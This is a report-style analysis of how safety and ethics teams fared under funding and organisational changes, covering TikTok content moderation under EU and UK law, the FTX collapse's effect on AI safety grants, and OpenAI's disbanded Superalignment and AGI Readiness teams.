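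Microsoft also still does part of the ethics and society team's old work. It now gives engineers detailed guidance on applying its rules, has responsible-AI specialists who answer their questions, and runs a programme for risks from new AI capabilities. These measures address the complaint that designers could not see how the principles applied to them, although the people doing this work are now part of a system for checking compliance.

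Meta's two former teams are harder to trace because neither kept its name. Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, became AI ethics lead at OpenAI in August 2025 and left within a year, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. The tool Meta dropped in 2023 lost its main purpose when the company decided in January 2025 to end third-party fact-checking.

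Twitch was still unprofitable when it made a larger round of cuts in January 2024, according to Fortune (2024). *Amazon Layoffs affect Twitch employees, including Trust and Safety Team* (ZT, 2025) reported that the trust and safety team lost more people in October 2025, when Amazon cut over 14,000 jobs. Less than two weeks before those cuts, safety failures at Twitch's convention had drawn heavy criticism. In 2023, the team had lost only its proportional share of jobs because it was an operational function, but this did not protect it from later cuts as Twitch kept losing money.

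Jigsaw survived the 2023 layoffs, but its best-known tool, Perspective API, will soon close. The tool estimates how likely readers are to find a comment abusive, and publishers have used it to decide which comments moderators should check first. Google will switch it off after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement mentions advances in AI and "new challenges" but not cost. Newer language models can do much of the same work.

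Researchers will find Perspective API harder to replace. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool as shared measuring equipment for studies of online speech and tests of language models. A researcher who used it to score comments in 2022 won't be able to score new ones the same way in 2027, and a different tool could make abuse appear to rise or fall when only the measurement has changed.

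## TikTok and online safety laws, 2023–2026

No law required the ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon, so managers were free to close them. Content review at TikTok has more legal protection, because the European Union and the United Kingdom now require large platforms to act against illegal and harmful material. TikTok has still cut its moderators heavily, so it is a good test of whether legal duties keep safety staff in place. The case shows little about funding contractions, because TikTok kept gaining users and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, was highly profitable when the cuts began.

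### What the laws require

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to TikTok since August 2023. Its strictest rules are for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, such as harm to children or elections, and take steps to reduce them. They must also let people report illegal content, act on the reports and allow users to challenge decisions. Outside auditors check their compliance every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines.

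These companies must also publish the number of people who moderate content for the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), they must do so every six months, within two months of the end of each period.

The DSA does not specify how many moderators a platform needs. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, confirmed that it sets no "specific rules about the resources" for moderation, but added that platforms should dedicate enough resources to it. The act comes closest to requiring human reviewers in its rules on complaints, under which qualified staff must supervise decisions and software alone may not make them. A platform could probably meet that requirement with a small group of supervisors.

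The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 similarly requires platforms to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, take proportionate measures against both, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children's safety in July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The act sets no minimum number of moderators either, and it has no equivalent of the EU's six-monthly counts, so outsiders know much less about staffing in the UK.

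### Moderator numbers in the EU

The number of people moderating TikTok for the EU peaked at 6,354 in the first half of 2024 and had fallen by 41% two years later. The figures below for 2023 come from TikTok's first report (TikTok, 2023) and a second report for the end of that year. Figures from later reports come from press accounts by Kroet (2024), The Star (*TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe*, 2025) and Social Media Today.

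| Period | Moderators for the EU | Monthly EU users (millions) | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6,125 | 136 (calculated) | 45 |
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 | – | – |
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 | 150 | 42 |
| July–December 2024 | 5,807 | 159 | 37 |
| January–June 2025 | about 4,530 (calculated) | 170 | 27 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 (calculated) | 180 (calculated) | 20 |
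| January–June 2026 | 3,738 | 189 | 20 |

The figures for September 2023 and early 2025 were calculated using Social Media Today's report that by mid-2025 TikTok had 26% fewer moderators and 25% more users than in September 2023. Over the whole period, the number of users rose by about 39% and the number of moderators fell by 39%.

A change in counting may explain some of the fall. Platforms had to start using a new reporting template in July 2025, just as TikTok's count dropped by another 19%. The template can't explain the earlier 26% fall, which happened under the old format.

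*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the new transparency reports from the eight largest social media platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database "without undue delay". In the second half of 2025, TikTok sent no records on 36 days, and its median delay was 17.6 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat had almost no delay.

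The DSA allows moderator numbers to vary widely, as figures from other platforms show. In 2023 YouTube reported 7,319 moderators and X only 2,294, according to Digital Watch's *X has by far the least number of content moderators among VLOPs*. These figures may overstate the staff available to EU users. X had told Australia's regulator that it had 2,356 moderators worldwide in May 2023, so its EU figure probably included almost everyone who might review a European post.

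TikTok's moderators were spread very unevenly across languages. At the end of 2023, it had 2,334 for English, 837 for German and 650 for French, but only ten for Latvian, nine for Lithuanian, seven for Estonian and none for Irish or Maltese. TikTok's claim to cover at least one official language of every member state, which Kroet contrasts with these figures, is technically correct because English is an official language of both Ireland and Malta. A team of seven can hardly review posts around the clock, and losing a few members would make this even harder.

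### The cuts

A member of the European Parliament wrote in a parliamentary question, *Lay-off of TikTok’s entire content moderation team in the Netherlands*, that TikTok had dismissed its entire team of 300 moderators in the Netherlands late in 2024. The member doubted that TikTok could judge illegal content or disinformation without staff in the country who knew the language and the context. But TikTok had reported only 162 Dutch-language moderators a year earlier. Unless that number had nearly doubled, many of the 300 were reviewing other languages, and the layoffs did not necessarily leave Dutch users without reviewers.

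In February 2025 TikTok laid off trust and safety staff in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Europe, The Journal reported. The next month it told the Irish government that about 300 jobs in Dublin were at risk, roughly 10% of its Irish workforce, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025). Unions later accused it of continuing to dismiss people in smaller, "quiet" batches. Eurofound also recorded that in July TikTok announced plans to cut 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin and give the work to AI or outside contractors.

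In October 2024, TikTok told at least 125 of its roughly 500 safety staff in Britain that they might lose their jobs, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). The main duties of the Online Safety Act were not yet in force. TikTok still announced plans to cut hundreds more UK jobs in August 2025, weeks after the children's safety duties took effect. Without published counts, it is hard to say how much moderation capacity UK users lost.

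TikTok began another round of job cuts on 1 July 2026. Dublin had the largest known safety cuts. TikTok put 667 jobs there at risk and proposed 321 new ones that affected staff could apply for, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff* (2026). The company expected a net loss of about 300 jobs. Most of the affected jobs were in trust and safety.

By an employee's estimate, TikTok cut about 20 trust and safety jobs in Singapore (AsiaOne, *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring*, 2026). It also dismissed staff in Malaysia, but the number is unknown. In Indonesia, more than 450 people lost their jobs in the technology unit of its shopping business (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). The Indonesian job losses should not count as safety cuts, because the company described them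 as a reorganisation of research and development (Cher, *TikTok slashes content moderation teams globally; Singapore among markets affected*, 2026). In August, TikTok announced that it would close its office in Nashville, Tennessee, and lay off 250 people, including moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

### TikTok's reasons and the objections

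TikTok said it was reorganising to "strengthen our global operating model for trust and safety", partly by concentrating staff in fewer places. It did not publicly blame AI for the Singapore cuts. In messages seen by The Irish Times, it told Dublin staff that some of their work would go to TikTok offices in other countries, outside contractors and automated systems. According to Net Influencer, the company also said it was moving resources from older frontline tasks to specialised jobs that need more judgement.

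One Dublin employee told The Irish Times that the workload for the affected jobs had fallen and that the company didn't expect it to rise again. The employee had seen AI use increase but did not think it was the main reason for the cuts. However, automation may have reduced the workload if software now removes posts that human reviewers would once have checked.

The Dublin plan also affected people who help keep automated review accurate. TikTok proposed moving quality assurance to other regional offices, according to the Irish Examiner's *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland*. Jobs on a data-labeling team were also at risk. Blackwell notes that moderation software depends on large numbers of such workers, who turn cultural context into examples a computer can learn from. Moving this work does not necessarily reduce its quality, but if quality falls, the software's mistakes become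 more likely and harder to notice.

The Communications Workers' Union, which represents some of the Dublin staff, argued in an open letter that only good-quality jobs could provide the quick policy responses and oversight that safety requires. According to the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*, the union also called for more regulatory oversight and listed investigations of TikTok by the European Commission and by authorities in Ireland, France and Spain. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, and the investigations do not show that TikTok has too few moderators.

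The Commission told legislators in January 2025 that it was watching TikTok's compliance and would take formal steps if appropriate. Its later preliminary findings against TikTok have included faults in the company's advertising archive, researchers' access to its data and the design of the service. In July 2026 it reached the preliminary view that minors' accounts were not safe enough, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. One reason was that minors could make their accounts public, a setting that hiring more moderators would not change.

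### Automated and human review compared

TikTok's software checks each upload before other people can see it. The software removes the clearest violations and sends doubtful cases to human moderators, who also review user reports, appeals and videos that become popular. TikTok said in its 2023 reports that misinformation, hate speech and harassment need more human understanding of context.

The software's share of removals has grown quickly. In the last quarter of 2023, it made 49% of removals under TikTok's main content rules. By the first half of 2024, it was removing 80% of offending videos, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok transparency report reveals its EU content moderation efforts*, and by early 2026 its share of removals was 94.1%. These figures are not fully comparable. TikTok reported 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025 and about 104 million a year later, while its EU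 audience grew only 11%. TikTok had probably begun counting more kinds of removal, and many of the additional ones may have been easy for software.

Automation has also spread to sensitive subjects. Social Media Today reported that between 2023 and early 2025, the automated share rose from 49% to 90% for mental and behavioural health and from 38% to 77% for the safety of young users. But TikTok's own report for late 2023 lists 12,001 automated removals out of 1.9 million in the youth category, less than 1%. Either TikTok used different measures or one of the figures is wrong.

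TikTok reports an accuracy rate as evidence of moderation quality, which the automated share does not measure. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave the rate as 99.2% for early 2025. For the second half of 2025, TikTok said 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. These figures imply that the error rate tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, as the number of moderators fell, although the new template may also have changed how accuracy was measured.

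TikTok's reported error rate depends heavily on which decisions it includes. For September 2023, TikTok reported a rate of about 6%, based on the outcomes of users' appeals. It then changed the definition and covered more kinds of decision, and the rate for the next quarter was 1.4%. In that quarter, users appealed against about 1.59 million removals and restrictions, and TikTok reversed about 945,000, or roughly six for every ten appeals, though it warns that some reversals belong to appeals from an earlier quarter. The reversals were 1.3% of all 74 million removals and restrictions. This is so close to the published error rate that TikTok probably counts a decision as correct if nobody appeals.

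The accuracy rate also does not count harmful posts that the software misses. Suppose 200 of 10,000 videos break the rules, and the software removes 100 videos, 99 of them correctly. Its accuracy rate is 99%, but it has missed 101 of the 200 harmful videos. Human reviewers also miss harmful videos, and TikTok does not publish a comparable rate for them.

Error rates by country do not show that automation works worst in small languages. In late 2023 the rate was 2.8% in Greece, 2.4% in both Germany and Latvia, and 0.4% in Slovakia. Germany's rate was high even though German had more moderators than any language except English. But these figures depend on how readily people in each country appeal, and they don't count hate speech in Latvian that nobody removed.

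There is little independent evidence on the quality of automated review. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million decisions by eight platforms, found that software made the vast majority of them and that the EU's database has no information on language. Researchers therefore cannot use the database to compare the quality of review across languages. TikTok (2025) reported that independent dispute bodies, which reconsider individual cases, disagreed with it in 17 of the 59 cases they closed in the second half of 2024. People who take a case that far usually have a strong complaint, so the 29% does not represent ordinary decisions. This evidence does not establish whether automated review is as good as human review overall.

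### What the law protected

The DSA protects compliance staff much more directly than moderators. A very large platform must have compliance officers who are independent of its operational teams. Their head reports directly to the company's top management, which must approve any decision to remove that person. The platform also needs people to prepare the risk assessments, the six-monthly reports and the material for auditors. TikTok doesn't publish how many people do this work, so the evidence that it kept these jobs is indirect. The duties still apply, and TikTok still publishes the reports.

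TikTok also became faster at some tasks that the law makes companies measure as its number of moderators fell. In the first half of 2025 it cut its median response time to government orders from six hours to three, even though it received many more of them. Its median response time to trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority under the DSA, fell by 20 hours. These are TikTok's own figures, but they suggest that it protected the work regulators were most likely to check.

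The DSA did not protect the number of moderators, their location or their status as employees. TikTok can meet its duties under the law with employees, contractors or software, and contractors and software are often cheaper. The DSA may have encouraged some hiring at first, since the number of moderators rose by 4% between September 2023 and the first half of 2024. It also made public the later fall, which TikTok might otherwise never have disclosed.

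TikTok must publish its figures for the second half of 2026 by the end of February 2027, and these will be the first to cover the July cuts. If its count of moderators includes the contractors who take over the work, the total may hardly change.

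## The FTX collapse of 2022 and grants for AI safety

In 2022, much of the AI safety research done outside companies depended on a few wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX failed that November, his grants stopped within days, the sharpest loss of funding AI safety research has had. Some recipients later had to give money back.

### The FTX Future Fund

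The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, such as preventing pandemics and making advanced AI safe. It planned to spend at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*.

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff chose the largest ones. It also gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to fund projects they found. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also held an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications, and accepted 69 of them.

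AI projects received 76 of the 262 grants but only about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Regrantors made 60 of the 76. *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, an account by someone who received a regrant, mentions many independent AI safety researchers among the recipients. By August the total for AI safety was about $32 million. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, spent roughly $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

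Published totals for the autumn differ. The fund had pledged more than $160 million to over 110 non-profits by September, according to Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations*. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds $50 million from regrantors. The fund's June total already included regrants, so the higher figure may count them twice.

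*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* repeats a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. But Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees had led a $580 million funding round for the AI company Anthropic, so most of the $530 million was probably an investment in that one company.

Berger (2024) admits in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy, another donor, had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks.

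### November 2022

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. The staff could no longer process payments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

The immediate cause was fraud at FTX, not a general shortage of money, although technology shares and cryptocurrencies had been doing badly all year. For grantees, the effect was the same as that of a very sudden funding contraction. Some had hired staff or left jobs because they had been promised grants, then received nothing. Others had received the money but didn't know whether they could keep it.

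### How clawback worked

When a company goes bankrupt, its new managers gather what it owned and divide it among the people it owes, including, in this case, FTX's customers. They can also demand the return of payments the company made before it failed. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, by a lawyer at Open Philanthropy, describes two kinds of claim.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which for FTX meant from 13 August 2022. It stops a failing company from paying its favourite creditors first. A fraudulent conveyance claim goes back two years and does not require the recipient to have done anything wrong. The managers of the bankrupt estate can argue that the company moved money to keep it from creditors, or that it was insolvent and received too little in return. Grants are vulnerable to the second argument because a donor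 receives nothing of financial value for them.

Grantees who had already spent their money were still at risk, because the managers could claim the value of a payment even if the original dollars were gone. Suppose a researcher received $60,000 in July 2022 and had spent $45,000 on rent and computing by November. The payment was too early for a preference claim, but the managers could still seek the full $60,000 through a fraudulent conveyance claim. They could also bring claims against people a grantee had paid, such as subcontractors.

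A claim usually began with a letter. The recipient could repay, negotiate a smaller sum or fight in court. Coinlive reported that FTX's new managers warned they would sue recipients who did not return the money, and would ask for interest. *Clawbacks probably don't spend FTX grantee money* urged grantees to leave the funds untouched, if at all possible, until the law was clearer. A group that followed this advice immediately had less money to operate on, even if it never received a letter.

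The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align AI with human interests, had received $1.25 million from FTX. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it set the full amount aside. It had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace it. That November, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of the same size to ARC over two years. By 2024, ARC had returned the FTX money, minus its legal and administrative costs.

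In October 2023 FTX asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to obtain information about at least $6.5 million it had transferred to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The request was part of an investigation and did not establish that the centre owed anything. Outside AI safety, Stanford University promised to return $5.5 million in FTX donations, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*.

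FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. According to a court-appointed examiner quoted in Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, they recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, an average of at most about $1.4 million each. The lawyers concluded that the smallest donations were not worth the cost of pursuing. But Molly, who followed the case for Open Philanthropy's legal team, knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received letters.

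Some organisations that repaid FTX may have been able to register as creditors and get money back, according to *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*, whose anonymous writer had dealt with FTX's lawyers. A small grantee would have needed legal advice to know this. *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2024) reports that the deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024. Until then, a researcher with a modest grant could not be sure of keeping it.

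### Open Philanthropy's smaller fortune

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the obvious donor to fill the gap. It advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving. None of the money it directed was in FTX, but its available assets fell by about half during 2022. Berger, its chief executive, attributes much of the loss to the fall in Meta's share price. Meta's mass layoffs came after the same fall.

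The two losses compounded each other. Suppose Open Philanthropy and FTX were each expected to give $100 to reduce catastrophic risks. Without FTX, the total drops from $200 to $100. If Open Philanthropy then halves its giving to match the fall in its assets, the total drops to $50, a quarter of what recipients had expected. The real proportions were uncertain, but Berger estimates that the loss of FTX alone more than halved expected future funding in these areas.

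The case is a partial example of correlated funding, in which several sources of money tend to shrink together for the same reason. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried both made their fortunes in technology, and technology shares and cryptocurrencies both fell in 2022. The fraud was a separate problem that turned the fall in Bankman-Fried's wealth into a total loss.

Karnofsky (2022), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced on 10 November in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that the organisation would pause most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. It would still honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants.

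During the pause, staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's. For any two grants, they asked which they would keep if they could keep only one. They worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years, and set the minimum standard for new grants accordingly. The pause had ended by about the start of 2023.

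Open Philanthropy's new standard was much higher. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) estimates that about 40% of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, by value, would have passed outright and about 70% would have passed under certain conditions, with 55% as the best single estimate.

Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's spending in these areas to stay flat or rise, rather than fall by 45%, because good projects that had lost other funding were now competing for the same money. An established grantee could therefore lose its support even if its donor spent as much as before.

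When Open Philanthropy's assets shrank, much of the resulting cut in funding fell on global health charities. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell but gave $350 million. It later cut this funding to $100 million a year. Berger explained that most global health grants offered similar value for money, so a slightly higher standard excluded many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks varied much more in value, and the best ones still met it easily.

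### Emergency grants

Later in November, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from FTX grantees working on AI risk, pandemics or building the effective altruism community. Grantees could apply if their money had never arrived or if they wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the value of continuity, but it applied its higher standard and warned that it might reject a sizeable share of applicants.

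It did not expect to offer insurance against clawbacks. One commenter on the announcement explained that insurance might backfire, because FTX's lawyers would have little reason to sue a penniless student but much more reason to sue one with a rich insurer.

Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, announced its own emergency funding on 13 November. Others proposed crowdfunding and set up a job-matching service for affected grantees.

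Commenters on Karnofsky's statement disagreed about how many projects to rescue. One, writing as Jakob, argued that FTX's grantees were an unusually good opportunity because someone had already checked their plans and they had already started work. Jakob added that if donors abandoned them, future founders might be less willing to take risks. James Ozden replied that FTX had approved projects when money was plentiful and that some might never find another donor. He suggested three-month grants to help people move on from failed projects.

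Whether Jakob or Ozden was right depends largely on how carefully FTX had chosen its grants. The regrantors' quick approvals give some support to Ozden's caution, but they could have chosen well despite deciding quickly. His proposal also dealt with a harm that value-for-money rankings can miss: researchers with mediocre projects still have rent to pay, and may leave the field for good if their income stops overnight.

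Open Philanthropy ended up helping "some of those organizations", in Berger's words, but neither of his annual reviews gives the total amount or says how many organizations it helped. ARC was the kind of organization that was easiest to help, because it was already an Open Philanthropy grantee, had a clear record and needed replacement funding that a large donor could approve in one decision.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

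Individuals and small projects often turned to the Long-Term Future Fund. Its typical AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth the size of Open Philanthropy's. In August 2023, nine months after FTX failed, the fund's managers publicly asked for donations.

*LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) calculates the fund's shortfall. The fund wanted to make $1 million of grants a month for six months and needed $200,000 for running costs, a total of $6.2 million. It expected about $700,000 in donations, and Open Philanthropy had promised to add $2 for every $1. That would bring in $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million, or two thirds of the budget.

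Many applicants had just finished MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and wanted to continue projects they had started there. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought these applications were better than usual and very urgent. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety applications he had reviewed, far more than the fund could afford.

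FTX was only one cause of the shortage. Linch and calebp also blamed weak technology shares and cryptocurrencies, which had made ordinary donors poorer. Open Philanthropy, which had provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022, had also replaced its guaranteed support with the matching offer. It did so because both organisations wanted more independence from each other, and the change would have strained the fund even in a good year.

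Within about two weeks of the appeal, the fund had raised $1.1 million, which matching increased to $3.3 million, and its managers no longer considered it very short of money for the six months. *EA Funds organisational update* reports that donors had used up the full $3.5 million of matching by 21 December.

### Which work continued

Well-known alignment groups mostly kept operating. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety received $4 million from Open Philanthropy and published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which many leading researchers signed. AI Impacts, a research group, had received $250,000 from the Future Fund for a survey of AI experts, according to *FTX grants*, a list of the fund's awards. In 2023 it received $341,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

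New groups had a harder time finding money, though at least some survived. Apart Research, which had a $95,000 grant from the Future Fund to set up an AI safety organisation, was still operating in 2023. That year a new programme, Lightspeed Grants, had about $5 million to give and received roughly 600 applications, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023). Even at $50,000 per grant, it could have funded only one applicant in six.

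Training continued, but paid work afterwards became harder to find. MATS accepted about 60 people from 460 applications for its summer 2023 programme. Some of them then joined the queue of applicants at the Long-Term Future Fund, so a young researcher could spend two months with a good mentor and have no income the following month.

The effect on individual grantees and students is the hardest to trace. The Future Fund's awards included $50,000 for one student's master's degree. A student who gave up a place on a course, or an independent researcher who went back to software engineering, had no reason to announce it. The absence of well-known closures is therefore weak evidence of how many people left alignment research.

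Some groups working on other catastrophic risks shrank. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) reported that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had made massive cuts and that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had also shrunk. Over the same period, a growing share of the money went to AI. FTX's failure is unlikely to be the only reason for this shift, because the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022 drew donors' attention to AI.

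Donors also became less willing to pay for expensive extras. Open Philanthropy had helped buy Wytham Abbey, a conference and retreat venue near Oxford, when FTX's promises made money seem abundant. It later asked the owners to sell. Berger writes that the purchase would not have met the new standard.

### How long the recovery took

Funding for AI safety probably took two to three years to recover, but the estimates are rough. In July 2023 the researcher Stephen McAleese projected that the main donors would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape* repeats the figure but questions it, because the projection seems to leave out some of Open Philanthropy's expected grants.

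The estimated combined funding from three private grantmakers that continued after FTX failed hardly grew the following year. The 2024 figures come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

| AI safety grants (estimates) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | $4 million |
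| **Total** | **$80.3 million** | **$80.8 million** |

After adjusting for inflation, all grants to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, according to a comment on *Historical EA funding data*. The data excluded the Future Fund, so the actual fall from the 2022 peak was larger. The data also left out some newer donors, and another commenter cited a broader count in which total effective altruism funding rose between 2023 and 2024.

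In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* still described pressing gaps in AI safety but noted that new donors were arriving. Growth was clearer in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million that year, over twice its 2024 figure, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund* reports that by the time the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close, donors were discussing how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

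### Was the damage small?

Other donors probably limited the damage. The Future Fund's known AI safety grants came to about $32 million, which other donors could largely replace. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $18 million in total in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023 alone. The Future Fund had also existed for only nine months, so few established groups had come to depend on it, and some of the lost grants had probably gone to weak projects.

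Donors found it easier to replace the money than the people who decided how to spend it. The Future Fund's regrantors could find an unknown researcher and get a small grant approved in three days. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. Its grants to reduce catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff handling them had only doubled. A $1 million grant to a large organisation was worth that grantmaker's time, but giving the same amount to 40 researchers in grants of $25,000 was much more work.

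The comparison with $32 million also leaves out the growth that people had planned for. *Observations on the funding landscape* puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with what donors had expected. Much of that money might never have arrived even without the fraud, since it depended on cryptocurrency prices, but people had already chosen careers and founded organisations expecting it.

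The claim that the damage was small is therefore fairly convincing for established alignment groups but much weaker for newcomers. Luck also helped the recovery. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had regained about half of what it lost in 2022, and ChatGPT had made AI safety a subject of worldwide interest. If Meta's shares had stayed down and the public had remained indifferent, Open Philanthropy would have had less to give and fewer new donors to share the cost.

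## OpenAI and Google, 2024–2026: safety teams split or moved while money was plentiful

OpenAI closed or rearranged its safety teams five times between May 2024 and July 2026, including one change whose extent it disputes. Google moved a safety team in September 2026. Neither company was short of money. Microsoft alone had invested $11 billion in OpenAI by early 2023. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion by August 2026. OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing, which CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* put at a potential $1 trillion. A funding contraction cannot explain these changes, so they help show what else can end a safety team.

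### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Alignment researchers need a lot of it because they test most of their ideas on working models.

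The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. It got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

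According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Whether that broke the promise depends on how one reads it, and one of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise was worth 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company then bought more chips and used 250 units the following year, the team's five units would be 2% of the total. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years and most of its share in the fourth, but the team no longer existed by then. The refused requests are better evidence that the team had low priority, because they don't depend on the promise's wording.

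OpenAI also lost many of its other researchers on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that year. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024. He described those who had resigned as "individually giving up". Kokotajlo had quit in protest himself, so he was not a neutral source, but he also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Closing Superalignment therefore ended a shared research programme and its claim on computing power, but some of the research continued elsewhere.

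### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining members to other teams. The team's size is unclear. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, treated the resignation as one in a series of departures. Like the ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta, AGI Readiness was advisory, and OpenAI could keep building and selling models without it.

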